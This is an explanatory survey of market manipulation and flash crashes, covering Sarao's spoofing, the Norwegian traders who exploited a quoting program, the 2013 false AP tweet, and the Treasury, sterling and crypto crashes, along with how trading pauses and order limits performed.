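Researchers who study spoofing usually have to guess which orders were false. Sarao's case is unusual because he admitted to thousands of them. These are the court's figures for his three main techniques:

| Technique | Sample | Average price move while active | Profit per contract on genuine trades, compared with his other trading | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
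| Layered sell orders, several ticks away | 3,653 activations, 19,888 orders | Fall of more than 1 tick | At least 1.7 times | $9.7 million |
| Orders kept at the back of the queue, at or near the best price | 2,136 orders | More than half a tick | At least 3.2 times | $1.3 million |
| Flashed orders for 2,000 contracts at the best price | About 800 orders | No figure given | More than 16 times | $1.9 million |

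Sarao earned more per contract when his false orders stood nearer the best price. This is consistent with more programs reacting to orders near the market, though he may also have picked better moments for the flashed orders. He could profit from small price moves. On 4 May 2010 he bought and sold 65,015 contracts and made $876,823, about $13.50, or roughly one tick, for each contract bought and sold.

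The price moves in the table don't cleanly measure the effect of the false orders, because Sarao decided when to switch the program on and may have done so when the price was already likely to fall. His genuine trading could also have moved the price. The CFTC's expert, Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor at Berkeley, tried to isolate the effect of the orders with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each quantity, such as prices or orders, from recent values of all of them. Adding a single order to the equations shows how the predicted price changes once other traders' reactions are included.

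Hendershott estimates that an order to sell 1,000 contracts at the fourth to seventh price levels lowers the price by about 0.3 basis points, or 0.003%. The commentary *A Matter of Magnitudes* converts this to about a seventh of a tick. If the effect grows in proportion to size, the 2,000 contracts that Sarao's program typically displayed would lower the price by slightly more than a quarter of a tick. The court's figure for the average fall, more than one tick, is several times larger. Sarao's timing may account for much of the difference.

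In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books*, Fabre and Challet (2025) examined which orders in cryptocurrency trading would be useful to a spoofer. They trained a neural network to predict the probabilities of different price moves from recent orders, including their size and distance from the best price. They then used the network to calculate what a spoofer could expect to gain from each limit order that traders had submitted from 4 to 7 December 2024. They concluded that 31% of large orders could spoof the market.

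The 31% figure is based on the predicted effect of large orders, not on whether they were false. The data do not show the trader's intent, and an honest order of the same size in the same place would get the same score. The researchers also did not place false orders to test the predictions. They trained the network on orders that were presumably mostly genuine, and prices may move after a genuine order because the trader knew something. A false order might therefore move the price less than the network predicts. The sample also covers only four days of crypto trading, so the percentage should not be applied to the E-mini.

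### Did the orders cause the crash?

According to the case against Sarao, his program added thousands of contracts to the visible sell side, and other traders and their programs took the imbalance as a sign that the price would fall. In this account, some of them sold and some would-be buyers cancelled their orders, which lowered the price and left fewer buyers to absorb the fund company's contracts when it began to sell.

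Nobody disputes the first step, and the second is plausible, since many programs track the imbalance. The evidence about what other traders did on 6 May is much weaker. In their accounts of that day, the CFTC and the FBI identify no firm that sold or withdrew because of Sarao's orders. LaBerta reported that, on sample days in April and May 2010, the average imbalance in the book was about 500 contracts with the program off, while sell orders outnumbered buy orders by 3,000 with it on. But the difference of 2,500 is about the size of Sarao's own layered orders in those weeks, so it gives no sign that others added sell orders behind him or withdrew buy orders. They could have reacted by trading instead.

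Hendershott's estimate implies a fall of about 1.1 basis points for 3,600 contracts, while the E-mini fell 361 basis points during the program's long run. False orders probably have more effect when the market is thin and traders are nervous than on an average day, but even an effect twenty times the estimate would explain only about 6% of that fall.

The timing is a bigger problem, because the price began its steepest slide on 6 May about a minute after Sarao switched the program off. The CFTC itself said that the price typically rebounded when he did so. The layered orders were no longer in the book, so pressure from them cannot directly explain the slide. They could have had a delayed effect if traders who had cancelled buy orders earlier in the afternoon did not come back, and his manual orders may also have contributed. The authorities counted the manual orders up to 2:45 but gave no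 separate figure for the last five minutes of that period.

In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, first circulated in 2016, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the whole E-mini order book at millisecond resolution. Their data included orders that never traded, which Kirilenko and colleagues' data did not. They concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that he could hardly have foreseen it. They found the data consistent with the official account of the fund company's sale. They also warned that any claim about the causes of the crash needs heavy qualification.

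In *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*, the financial lawyer Steven Lofchie pointed out that Sarao had traded on more than 800 days, and asked how the CFTC could know that tactics with such limited effect on the other days had been so important on the day of the crash. He also objected that anyone who places an order "contributes" to the state of the book. The second objection is stronger, because Sarao's long record shows only that his orders were not enough to cause a crash by themselves. The same orders could still do more damage on a day when buyers were scarce.

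The feedback formula gives an idea of how scarce they would have had to be. Other traders' reactions would have had to multiply a first push of 1.1 basis points more than 400 times to produce the fall of nearly 5% between 2:41 and the pause, which requires a λβ of about 0.998. With λβ that close to 1, almost any ordinary sale, let alone the fund company's, could have set off the same fall.

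## A quoting program fooled by small trades, and news readers fooled by a false tweet

In Sarao's case, the US authorities named no program that had reacted to his false orders. Norwegian prosecutors had a much clearer record when they charged two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, with manipulating share prices in Oslo. Each had noticed that one firm's program raised its prices whenever anyone bought from it, however little they bought.

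### How the program changed its prices

The program belonged to Timber Hill, the automated-trading unit of the US firm Interactive Brokers. It acted as a market maker, keeping buy and sell orders in the book for most of the day. Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the judgment of Norway's Supreme Court, describes it most fully. The judgment refers to the men only as A and B, but press reports such as Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case* named them.

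When someone bought from the program, it raised its buying and selling prices, and when someone sold to it, it lowered both. This is sensible for a market maker, because a buyer may know something that it doesn't. But the program made the mistake of moving its prices however few shares had traded, even if most of the shares it had offered at the old price were still unsold. Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper that a handful of trades with the program had been enough to reveal the pattern, according to Information Age.

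The table shows a round trip with invented numbers. In this example, the program moves both prices by half a krone after every trade and offers to buy or sell up to 2,000 shares at a time.

| Trader's action | Price paid or received (kroner) | Program's buying price afterwards | Program's selling price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 100.00 | 101.00 |
| Buys 2,000 | 101.00 | 100.50 | 101.50 |
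| Buys 100 | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |
| Buys 100 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Buys 100 | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| Buys 100 | 103.00 | 102.50 | 103.50 |
| Buys 100 | 103.50 | 103.00 | 104.00 |
| Sells 2,000 | 103.00 | 102.50 | 103.50 |
| Sells 500 | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |

The trader pays 253,250 kroner for 2,500 shares and sells them for 257,250, a profit of 4,000 before fees. The 500 shares from the small purchases sell for the same 51,250 they cost, so the whole profit comes from selling the large block for two kroner more per share than it cost.

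If the program had taken size into account, the trader would have lost money. When 2,000 shares move its prices by half a krone, 100 shares should move them by 0.025. The five small purchases would have added only 0.125, the program's buying price would have reached 100.625, and the trader would have lost 0.375 on each share in the large block. Because the program in the invented example ignores size, λ, the price change per share traded, is twenty times as high for the small trades as for the large one. The trader can therefore use the small trades to push the price up and the large one to collect the profit.

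Larsen and Veiby also used the method in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They had to finish quickly, often within a few minutes, and in shares that few others traded, because another seller might otherwise use up the program's raised buy order first. They chose shares in the power company Hafslund and the shipping companies Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell. Prosecutors charged them with 72 instances between November 2007 and March 2008. These earned one man 243,000 kroner and the other about 156,000 before brokers' fees, an average of roughly 5,500 kroner per instance.

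The men's small purchases were real trades, on which they could lose money and sometimes did. This was not spoofing, because they did not rely on orders they meant to cancel.

### From conviction to acquittal

The trades set off automatic alarms at the Oslo exchange several times, and on 14 March 2008 the price of Odfjell's shares swung so much that the exchange paused trading in them. The exchange examined well over 100 suspicious cases, according to *Robotsaken* ("The Robot Case"), slides by Kjøde (2010) for a seminar at Norway's financial regulator. In October 2010 Oslo District Court gave the men suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 270,000 kroner in total. The court found that the men had made the small trades only to provoke a reaction from Timber Hill's program. An appeal court acquitted both men a year later, and the prosecutors took the case to the Supreme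 Court.

All five Supreme Court judges thought the trades met the legal definition of market manipulation. The small purchases gave a false impression of demand for the shares and produced artificial prices. The judges held that real trades could still be manipulation, and that an artificial price did not have to last. They relied here on a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a trader who had created an artificial price for one second.

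Three of the five nevertheless voted to acquit. Norwegian criminal law has an unwritten exception for conduct that a statute's wording covers but lawmakers did not mean to punish. Justice Webster, who wrote the majority opinion, applied it with some doubt. The expert witnesses and others in the market had described this kind of trading as generally accepted. The men had traded openly and spread no false information. Timber Hill had since stopped adjusting its prices in this way, which made the market more efficient.

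Webster also thought the trades had done little harm. The men usually left part of the program's offer untouched, so the experts believed other traders had no reason to think the shares had become more valuable. She said a firm might reasonably choose a crude program and accept some losses, because a better one could cost more. She was reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to such a program.

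Justice Tønder, in dissent, replied that the men's only aim had been to profit from prices they had distorted themselves, and that they could have reported the flaw to the regulator. He argued that fooling the program was different from outwitting a bad human trader, because a person would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, while the program kept making the same mistake for months. He also noted that the head of derivatives at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times, and that swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives. This weakens the majority's argument about harm, because the false prices affected at least one firm besides Timber Hill, although nobody proved that the bank lost money.

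The acquittal did not mean that traders could always legally mislead trading programs. The prosecutor, Knudsen (2012), stressed in *Robotsaken*, his slides on the case, that the outcome depended on the facts, that the majority had been in doubt, and that new EU rules on market abuse were coming.

The case shows that an attacker can exploit a fixed rule with little knowledge or computation. Larsen and Veiby watched how the program responded to a few trades and counted on it to respond the same way again. They did not have its code, and they did not have to calculate anything like the attacks that researchers have since computed against price predictors. As far as the court record shows, neither side used machine learning. A program that adjusted to its own losses might have stopped sooner, which is the best argument for learning in this case. But that argument applies to programs that nobody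 updates, and Timber Hill could fix its program by rewriting one rule.

### The false tweet of 23 April 2013

Larsen and Veiby's trades moved a few little-traded shares for minutes at a time, but on 23 April 2013 a false tweet briefly moved the whole US stock market. At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time, hackers posted from the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) news agency: "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". A group called the Syrian Electronic Army later claimed responsibility.

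The Dow Jones index dropped by about 145 points. The S&P 500 companies lost $136.5 billion in market value, according to a Reuters report in Firstpost's *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack, US regulator says* (2013). *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016), a study of trading on the Toronto Stock Exchange, gives the most precise timings. A fund listed there that tracks the S&P 500 fell 0.95% in just over two minutes. At 1:10:02 an AP reporter tweeted that hackers had taken over the account, and four seconds later a White House correspondent wrote that it seemed hacked. The fund then recovered as quickly as it had fallen.

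Dataminr, a firm that scans Twitter for investors, did not send an alert about the hoax until 1:11, when prices were already recovering, according to Carrier Management (2013). The paper *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) reports that the false tweet was retweeted about 4,000 times in less than a minute. It also notes that investors had good reason to trust a verified account belonging to a major news agency.

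### Did programs that read news start the selling?

Many people immediately blamed computers. Joe Saluzzi, a broker and long-standing critic of high-speed trading, told Zarroli (2013) of NPR News that companies sell news feeds that computers read and trade on automatically. In Dawn's *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*, he argued that people would not have reacted that way. But the speed of the fall is weak evidence for that, because two minutes is plenty of time for a person to read a twelve-word message and sell.

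Programs of the kind he described did exist. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, explains that Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters turned their articles into data for trading programs by tagging words and giving each a positive or negative score. A program could add up the scores, so a sentence containing "explosions", "White House" and "injured" would presumably count as very bad news. This is a fixed rule, much like Timber Hill's, and its result doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. But Gandel could not establish whether the two feeds included tweets. He also cites an estimate that nearly a third of high-frequency firms were considering using sources such as news articles, but we can't tell from it how many were already trading on them.

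*Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013), a Wall Street Journal article published two weeks after the hoax, makes the boldest claim by stating as fact that a program searching for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" started the selling. But it also reports that regulators had not identified any firm behind it. Rogow's sources were programmers and traders who could explain how such a program would work, and he does not report that any of them had seen its orders. One thought any computer science graduate could write such a program in less than a day.

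Eric Hunsader of Nanex, the data company that had also disputed the official account of the 2010 crash, thought that people sold first and that programs that follow the market joined in once prices were falling. According to Gandel, Hunsader saw no reaction from high-frequency firms until 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas a program matching keywords should react within milliseconds. The delay is the best evidence against the keyword theory, but it is not conclusive. A program might have waited for the first retweets or received tweets through a slow feed. The 15-second figure also depends on how closely the clocks at Twitter and the exchanges agreed. Baldauf and Mollner started their measurements ten seconds before the tweet because they were unsure how well Twitter's clock matched the Toronto exchange's.

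Prices could also have fallen because buyers withdrew. Carrier Management reported that trading firms pulled their buy orders while stop orders added to the selling. Both can happen without any program reading a headline. Hunsader said that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds, a faster drop than in 2010.

Baldauf and Mollner ranked the brokers on the exchange by how quickly their clients had placed orders at new prices that morning, then compared trading before and after the tweet. In the first moments after it, a faster broker's waiting orders traded about 12 fewer lots (usually of 100 shares) per second than a slower broker's, after allowing for their normal trading. From 1:08:10 to 1:10:00, they traded about 46 more lots per second. These results fit with fast firms cancelling outdated orders before others could trade against them, then quickly placing new ones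 at the new prices, while slower firms were left to trade at the old prices.

So the fast firms pulled their orders but came back, whereas many market makers in shares had stayed away on 6 May 2010. Their return may be one reason the fall stopped at about 1%, although the quick denial surely mattered too. The Toronto data do not show who started the selling, because they identify only brokers, each of which may act for many clients. They also do not show whether a client was reacting to the tweet or to falling prices in New York. A program that did not process news could have cancelled its orders because the E-mini was falling.

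The evidence that automated traders sped up the fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence that news-reading programs started it. Order records with account names, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for 2010, could show who sold first, but investigators would still have to find out what triggered each firm's program. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of false information fed to language-model traders, notes that its authors know of no published estimate of how many automated readers were involved. Researchers have shown the same tweet to language models, but those experiments test today's models and cannot show who was selling in 2013.

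Some firms' programs did not trade on the false tweet. Rogow describes traders whose systems checked other verified sources, the location of tweets and movements in the wider market, and shut themselves off when nothing confirmed the story. Most of these checks are simple rules too, and they make a single hacked account much less useful to an attacker. The check on market movements is weak because once other traders have started selling on a false report, the fall in prices will seem to confirm it.

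## Later crashes in Treasuries, sterling and crypto

Investigators never found a trigger as obvious as the 2013 hoax for the sharpest moves in US government bonds in October 2014 or in sterling in October 2016, although both markets are among the world's largest. The crypto crash of October 2025 followed news about tariffs, and exchanges did much of the selling themselves, under rules they had already published.

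### Treasuries, 15 October 2014

In the Treasury episode, prices shot up and then fell back, the reverse of a flash crash. Treasuries are the bonds the US government sells to borrow money. Traders usually quote a bond's yield, the annual return to someone who buys at today's price, and the yield falls when the price rises. The official account is the *Joint Staff Report* (2015) by the U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC.

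At 8:30 a.m. New York time, the government published slightly weak retail sales figures. The yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.11 percentage points in 25 minutes, when a surprise of that size would normally have moved it by about 0.02. Investors who had borrowed to bet on rising interest rates were already closing those bets, which probably added to the fall. The strangest move came an hour later, without any news. Between 9:33 and 9:39 the yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86%, and by 9:45 it was back at 1.99%. A ten-year bond gains about 9% in price for each percentage point its yield falls, so the price rose by roughly 1.4% in six minutes and lost most of that in the next six. The gap between the day's highest and lowest yields was 0.37 points. It had been wider on only three days since 1998, each time after major policy news.

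Depth had shrunk to about a fifth of its average for that time of day. In the simple model of price impact, that alone makes λ about five times as large. Two orders to buy futures on $300 million and $210 million of bonds arrived just as the rise began. They used up sell orders that other traders did not fully replace. Orders of that size were common, though, and the staff did not think these two had caused the rise.

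Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer, accounted for 74% of trading in the ten-year bond during the rise, compared with somewhat more than half normally. Some of their programs kept offering to sell, so the price moved in small steps instead of jumping. Others bought aggressively as the price climbed, mostly adding to their existing positions, so the staff doubted that these purchases were hedges. The firms' combined holdings hardly changed.

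The trading firms protected themselves by offering smaller quantities, but kept their buying and selling prices close together. The banks instead widened the gap between their prices, and for brief periods offered almost no bonds for sale.

The price may have turned at 9:39 because trading programs reacted to large sell orders in the order book. These orders, mainly in the thirty-year future, had been waiting beyond the ten visible price levels and came into view as the price rose. Most of them never traded. If programs did cause the turn, genuine orders had the effect that a spoofer wants from false ones. The only evidence for this explanation is that the price started to fall when the orders appeared.

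The staff found no single cause for the episode and could not explain two oddities. Trades in which a firm was both buyer and seller, probably because it ran several programs at once, made up 15% of trading in the ten-year bond during the rise, against less than 6% on comparison days, and accounted for nearly a fifth of the excess of buying over selling. A few firms that hardly traded that day also cancelled a very large number of orders far from the market price, and the cancellations briefly slowed the futures exchange's computers.

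### Sterling, 7 October 2016

The pound fell further and much faster. In the first stage, the market was still coping with the sales. At 00:07:03 in London, a pound cost $1.26, according to *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by central bank officials for the Bank for International Settlements. Eight seconds later it cost $1.2494, after £252 million had changed hands on the Reuters trading platform, nearly all of it in sales that filled waiting buy orders.

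At 00:07:15 the pound fell to $1.24, and the Chicago exchange paused trading in sterling futures for ten seconds. Within another 19 seconds, several currency platforms had run out of buy orders. The lowest trade on Reuters was at $1.1491, a fall of almost 9% in 38 seconds. The pound was back above $1.20 within a minute, and by 00:20 it had settled about 2.2% below where it started.

Early commentators blamed a Financial Times article about the French president's demand for tough Brexit negotiations, but the article appeared ten seconds after the fall began and repeated remarks that other websites had already reported. Traders also suggested a mistyped order, deliberate manipulation, or selling by small investors in Asia, without firm evidence for any of them.

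The amplifiers are clearer, and the most important was probably options hedging. Suppose a dealer has sold a client the right to sell the dealer £10 million at $1.24 per pound. As the pound falls, the client becomes more likely to use that right, which would force the dealer to buy the pounds for more than they are worth. The dealer protects itself by selling pounds in advance. It might have sold a total of £3 million when the price is $1.26, £5 million at $1.24 and £8 million at $1.22. Even a dealer with no opinion about where the pound is going therefore sells in response to a fall, and β measures this response.

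Twelve large banks gave UK supervisors figures on their options and on clients' orders to sell if the pound fell below set prices. Hedging the options and filling the orders could have produced up to £3.5 billion of sales between the top and the bottom of the fall, whereas total trading on Reuters and the Chicago exchange was just over £2 billion in the ten minutes around it. The banks may have sold less, since dealers can delay a hedge. Still, the potential selling was heaviest around $1.24, where the market broke down, and decreased near the price at which the fall stopped.

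Buyers also left. Some market-making programs used the futures price as an input, which was unavailable during the pause in futures trading. The BIS could not separate the effect of the pause from that of the fall before it. The time of day made the crash worse because few people trade sterling at midnight in London, and some of the staff on duty in Asia had tighter risk limits and little experience with the currency. Four of the five other sudden currency moves that the BIS lists also came at quiet times for the currency concerned.

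In *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later blamed investment banks and other dealers for amplifying the crash by withdrawing from the market. The BIS had concluded more broadly that firms of every type had withdrawn. More than a year after the crash, the FCA still could not say what had started it.

Neither official account attributes its episode to a trading program that learned its rules from data. The investigators studied orders and types of firm, which do not show whether a firm's program learned its rules or had them written by hand, so learned programs may have taken part in both episodes without being identified.

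### How a forced liquidation works

Much of the crypto trading in October 2025 was in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to the coin's. Traders deposit only a fraction of the contract's value as margin, and the exchange closes their position if the margin runs low.

Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 at an exchange and buys a contract on 0.1 bitcoin at $100,000 per coin. The position is worth $10,000, ten times the deposit. The exchange requires the trader to keep a margin of at least 1% of the position's value.

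| Bitcoin price | Value of the position | Margin left | Minimum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| $95,000 | $9,500 | $500 | $95 |
| $90,909 | $9,091 | $91 | $91 |
| $89,000 | $8,900 | −$100 | $89 |

When the price has fallen about 9%, to $90,909, the exchange takes over the position and sells it. If it gets more than $90,000 per coin, the trader's deposit covers the loss. If buyers are so scarce that it gets only $89,000, the loss exceeds the trader's $1,000 deposit by $100.

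Exchanges have two main ways to cover such a shortfall. A backstop fund can take over the position without selling it in the order book. If that isn't enough, the exchange can use auto-deleveraging, which closes the positions of traders on the winning side to balance the books. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, notes that researchers have done little work on the stability of these markets, even though traders use them for leverage.

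A trend-following program can be written to stop selling when the price falls too low, and its owner can switch it off. In a forced liquidation, the rules rather than the trader determine the price at which selling starts, whether a person or a program opened the position. The sale can push the price down to the level at which the next trader's margin runs out, so a chain reaction can happen without anyone misreading the market.

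### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

News about US tariffs triggered the crash. Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure*, cite an estimate that exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours. Outsiders can't examine most of these sales. Binance no longer publishes individual liquidations (Garcia Seuma, *Where does the criticality live?*, 2026), and outsiders can't fully check which profitable positions it closed (*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning*, 2026). The best evidence comes from Hyperliquid, a smaller exchange that records every trade publicly.

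Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used that record to estimate the feedback ratio, which corresponds to λβ in the formula for a falling price. He measured how far forced sales moved the price and how many more forced sales each price drop triggered. The table converts his figures to convenient units.

| Period (UTC) | Forced sales in the order book | Fall in price per $10 million sold | Forced sales per 1% fall | λβ |
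|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | $80 million | 0.10% | $3 million | 0.03 |
| 10 October, 18:00–20:50 | $55 million | 0.10% | $10 million | 0.10 |
| 20:50–21:20 | $644 million | 0.03% | $59 million | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | $71 million | 0.21% | $7 million | 0.14 |

In the worst half hour on Hyperliquid, each dollar of forced selling led to about 20 cents more. At that rate, the chain reaction makes the fall only 1.25 times as large as the initial shock alone would (1 divided by 0.8). The forced sales therefore seem to have resulted mostly from a large outside shock and only slightly from a chain reaction. About 88% of them came in the first thirty minutes. From 9 to 11 October, they took place at bitcoin prices between $100,700 and $122,700.

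A second estimate in the same paper gives a λβ of 0.12, but it is less convincing. It treats all $644 million of forced sales in the first half hour as the initial push and only the $89 million that followed as the reaction. Sales triggered by earlier ones within that half hour count as part of the push, so the estimate would be low even in a severe chain reaction.

Hyperliquid's backstop helped keep the ratio down by taking over 63% of the forced sales after the crash began. In the worst minute, 21:19, the exchange had $641 million of positions to liquidate, but only $64 million reached the order book.

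This protection came at the expense of traders with winning positions. Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions through auto-deleveraging that day, which *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) places between 21:16 and 21:21. *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) puts the deficit to be covered at $304.5 million and the amount taken from winning traders at $704.6 million. The paper calls the amount taken eight times what was needed, though its own figures give 2.3 times. Closing winning positions can also lead to selling on other exchanges. A trader who had bet on a fall to protect coins held on another exchange would lose that protection during the crash and might then sell the coins.

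The main weakness of the λβ estimate is that it covers only one exchange. Arbitrageurs keep prices similar across exchanges, so a forced sale on Hyperliquid can set off liquidations on Binance, which then push the price down on Hyperliquid. Garcia Seuma acknowledges that the ratio could be higher for the whole market, and he expects it to be higher on exchanges without a backstop like Hyperliquid's. Binance later reimbursed users $283 million, which he connects with how it had valued their collateral, the assets they had deposited as margin. If an exchange marks down a trader's deposited token, the margin shrinks, and this can trigger a liquidation even if the price of the trader's contract has not moved. It remains unknown how much of the $19 billion came from such markdowns, how much from the tariff news and how much from liquidations setting off one another.

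Garcia Seuma also checked whether the feedback formula could have given a warning. For 157 falls in the price of bitcoin, he estimated λβ beforehand and compared it with how strongly the fall was amplified. The formula predicts more amplification when λβ is higher, but he found no such relationship. One reason is that λ and β tended to offset each other. In the table, for example, the price moved least per dollar sold when a fall set off the most selling. He also had to infer β from the total value of open positions, which is a rough guide. The result suggests that λβ measured on a quiet day is of little use for predicting how bad the next crash will be, but it doesn't refute the idea of feedback.

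Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk provide some evidence of how a learned program would have performed in the crash. They fitted decision trees to Binance order-book data to predict prices three seconds ahead, then tested two trading strategies on recorded prices that included the crash. One strategy traded immediately against existing orders, and the other placed orders in the book and waited for someone to trade against them. The strategies' results diverged sharply during the crash. The researchers attributed this to adverse selection, the tendency of waiting orders to trade just before the price moves against them. Because trades in such a test can't affect the recorded prices, the test is not evidence that learned programs made the crash worse.

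### A simulation of bitcoin crashes

*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bitcoin market built from 66 sudden price falls between June 2020 and December 2024, so it does not model the October 2025 crash. A language model suggested how four types of trader would behave, such as how often they would cancel orders, but it did no trading itself. The researchers turned its suggestions into ranges, and 100 simple programs drew their settings from these ranges.

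A run counted as a crash if the price fell by at least 1.93% within a second. This happened in 17.6% of 500 runs with the language model's settings, in 15.2% with settings from earlier research, and in 0.8% with settings drawn from very broad ranges. So the language model's settings worked about as well as published values and much better than near-random guesses.

The study's main finding is a prediction that lowering "leverage" by one standard deviation would cut the crash rate from 17.6% to 13.6%, while reducing one-sided order flow would hardly change it. The researchers made this prediction with a regression on finished simulation runs and did not rerun the market with less leverage. They calculated the simulated traders' leverage from how fast the price was moving and how sharply that speed was changing, relative to volatility, rather than from borrowed money. The simulated market also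 had no data on liquidations. The study therefore found that crashes were more likely in runs where the price was already moving abruptly. This is little evidence on whether limits on borrowing would prevent real crashes, although the result seems to fit with the crash of October 2025.

### Studies of many short crashes

To learn how high-speed traders usually behave, researchers have also studied large numbers of sudden price moves rather than single episodes. Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 crashes and upward spikes in US shares between 2006 and 2011 in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013). In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. People can hardly react that fast, and the researchers concluded that crowds of competing programs had produced the moves.

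Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined such events in the four most volatile months of the same period and blamed intermarket sweep orders. US rules normally stop an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than the best one available on another exchange. The sender of an intermarket sweep order takes over the duty to check the other exchanges, so the order can immediately fill at successively worse prices on a single exchange. If few buy orders were waiting, one large sell order of this type could produce ten falls in a row without any other program reacting. Speed alone therefore shows that computers handled the orders, but not that they were responding to one another.

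Studies that can identify fast traders disagree about how they behave during sharp price moves. Brogaard and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, studied about 45,000 of the most extreme ten-second price changes in large Nasdaq shares in 2008 and 2009. On average, high-frequency traders dampened the moves by buying when others were selling heavily and selling when others were buying. But when several shares moved sharply at the same time, they added to the pressure. Bellia and colleagues (2020), in *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, found that fast traders on the Paris exchange used up waiting orders during flash crashes, even when the exchange was paying them to supply such orders, and that slower traders did the buying.

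The studies may conflict partly because they counted different kinds of price moves. Most extreme ten-second moves are not flash crashes, and many never reverse because they reflect news. The results could also depend on which part of a fall each study covered. In May 2010, high-frequency traders bought as prices began to fall and sold later, so they would look helpful in a study of the first ten seconds of such a fall and harmful in a study of its last minutes.

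## Trading pauses and order limits, tested in August 2015 and May 2022

After the crash of May 2010, US regulators and exchanges began pausing trading in a share when its price moved too far too fast, and required brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. The EU later wrote similar rules for trading firms. The US pauses had their first serious test on 24 August 2015, when exchanges halted trading in hundreds of funds, often while prices were recovering. On 2 May 2022, a London trader's typing error tested one bank's own order checks.

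### Market-wide halts and price bands

A market-wide halt stops trading in all US shares. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. Neither 15-minute halt applies late in the afternoon. In May 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the crash didn't quite reach.

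The second mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down, applies to each share separately. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016), a paper by SEC staff, describes the rules in force that day. Each share had a reference price, which started as the opening price. When the average price over the last five minutes was at least 1% away from the reference price, that average became the new reference price. Nobody could trade outside a band around the reference price. For large companies and most actively traded funds, the band was 5% on either side for most of the day, and for most other shares it was 10%.

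If a large company's shares have a reference price of $50, they can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. Suppose a burst of selling uses up the buy orders, and sellers are now offering shares at $47.50, the lowest price allowed. If buyers take all those shares or the sellers cancel within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, all trading in the company's shares pauses for at least five minutes, and the exchange that lists them holds an auction to set a new price.

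A slower fall may never cause a pause, because the band moves with the price. If the five-minute average drops to $49.40, that becomes the reference price and the lower limit moves to $46.93. The band does prevent trades like the strangest ones of 2010, when Accenture shares sold for one cent. With a reference price of $30, nobody could have sold them below $28.50.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

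Worries about China's economy had already pushed prices down before New York opened. The E-mini fell to its limit of 5% below Friday's close, and trading in it paused from 9:25 to 9:30, according to the SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). SPY, the large fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35, but by 9:40 it was back above its opening price. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies traded at least 10% below Friday's close. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the note's main figures.

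In the opening minutes, buyers were scarce and depth in exchange-traded products (mostly funds like SPY) was more than 90% below its usual level, while trading volume was at least five times normal.

The market-wide halt did not take effect because the official S&P 500 index was out of date. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was late to open trading in many shares, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices. It therefore never showed a fall of more than 5.2%, although the shares in SPY were down as much as 8% at live prices, enough to trigger a halt.

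On August 24, 2015, Limit Up-Limit Down paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of about three each, and 220 were in other securities. Four out of five exchange-traded products had no pauses.

Gerig and Murphy compared 926 funds to find out why some paused and others didn't, leaving out leveraged funds, which have unusual bands. For each characteristic, they compared the top quarter of funds with the bottom quarter. Pauses were 7 times as likely among the funds with the largest jumps in volume, and 5 times as likely among those that had lost the most depth. Pauses were 21 times as likely among the funds that usually followed the S&P 500 most closely, which was the largest difference. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors sell this kind of fund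 when they want to get out of US shares quickly. A fund's size and its usual depth made no consistent difference.

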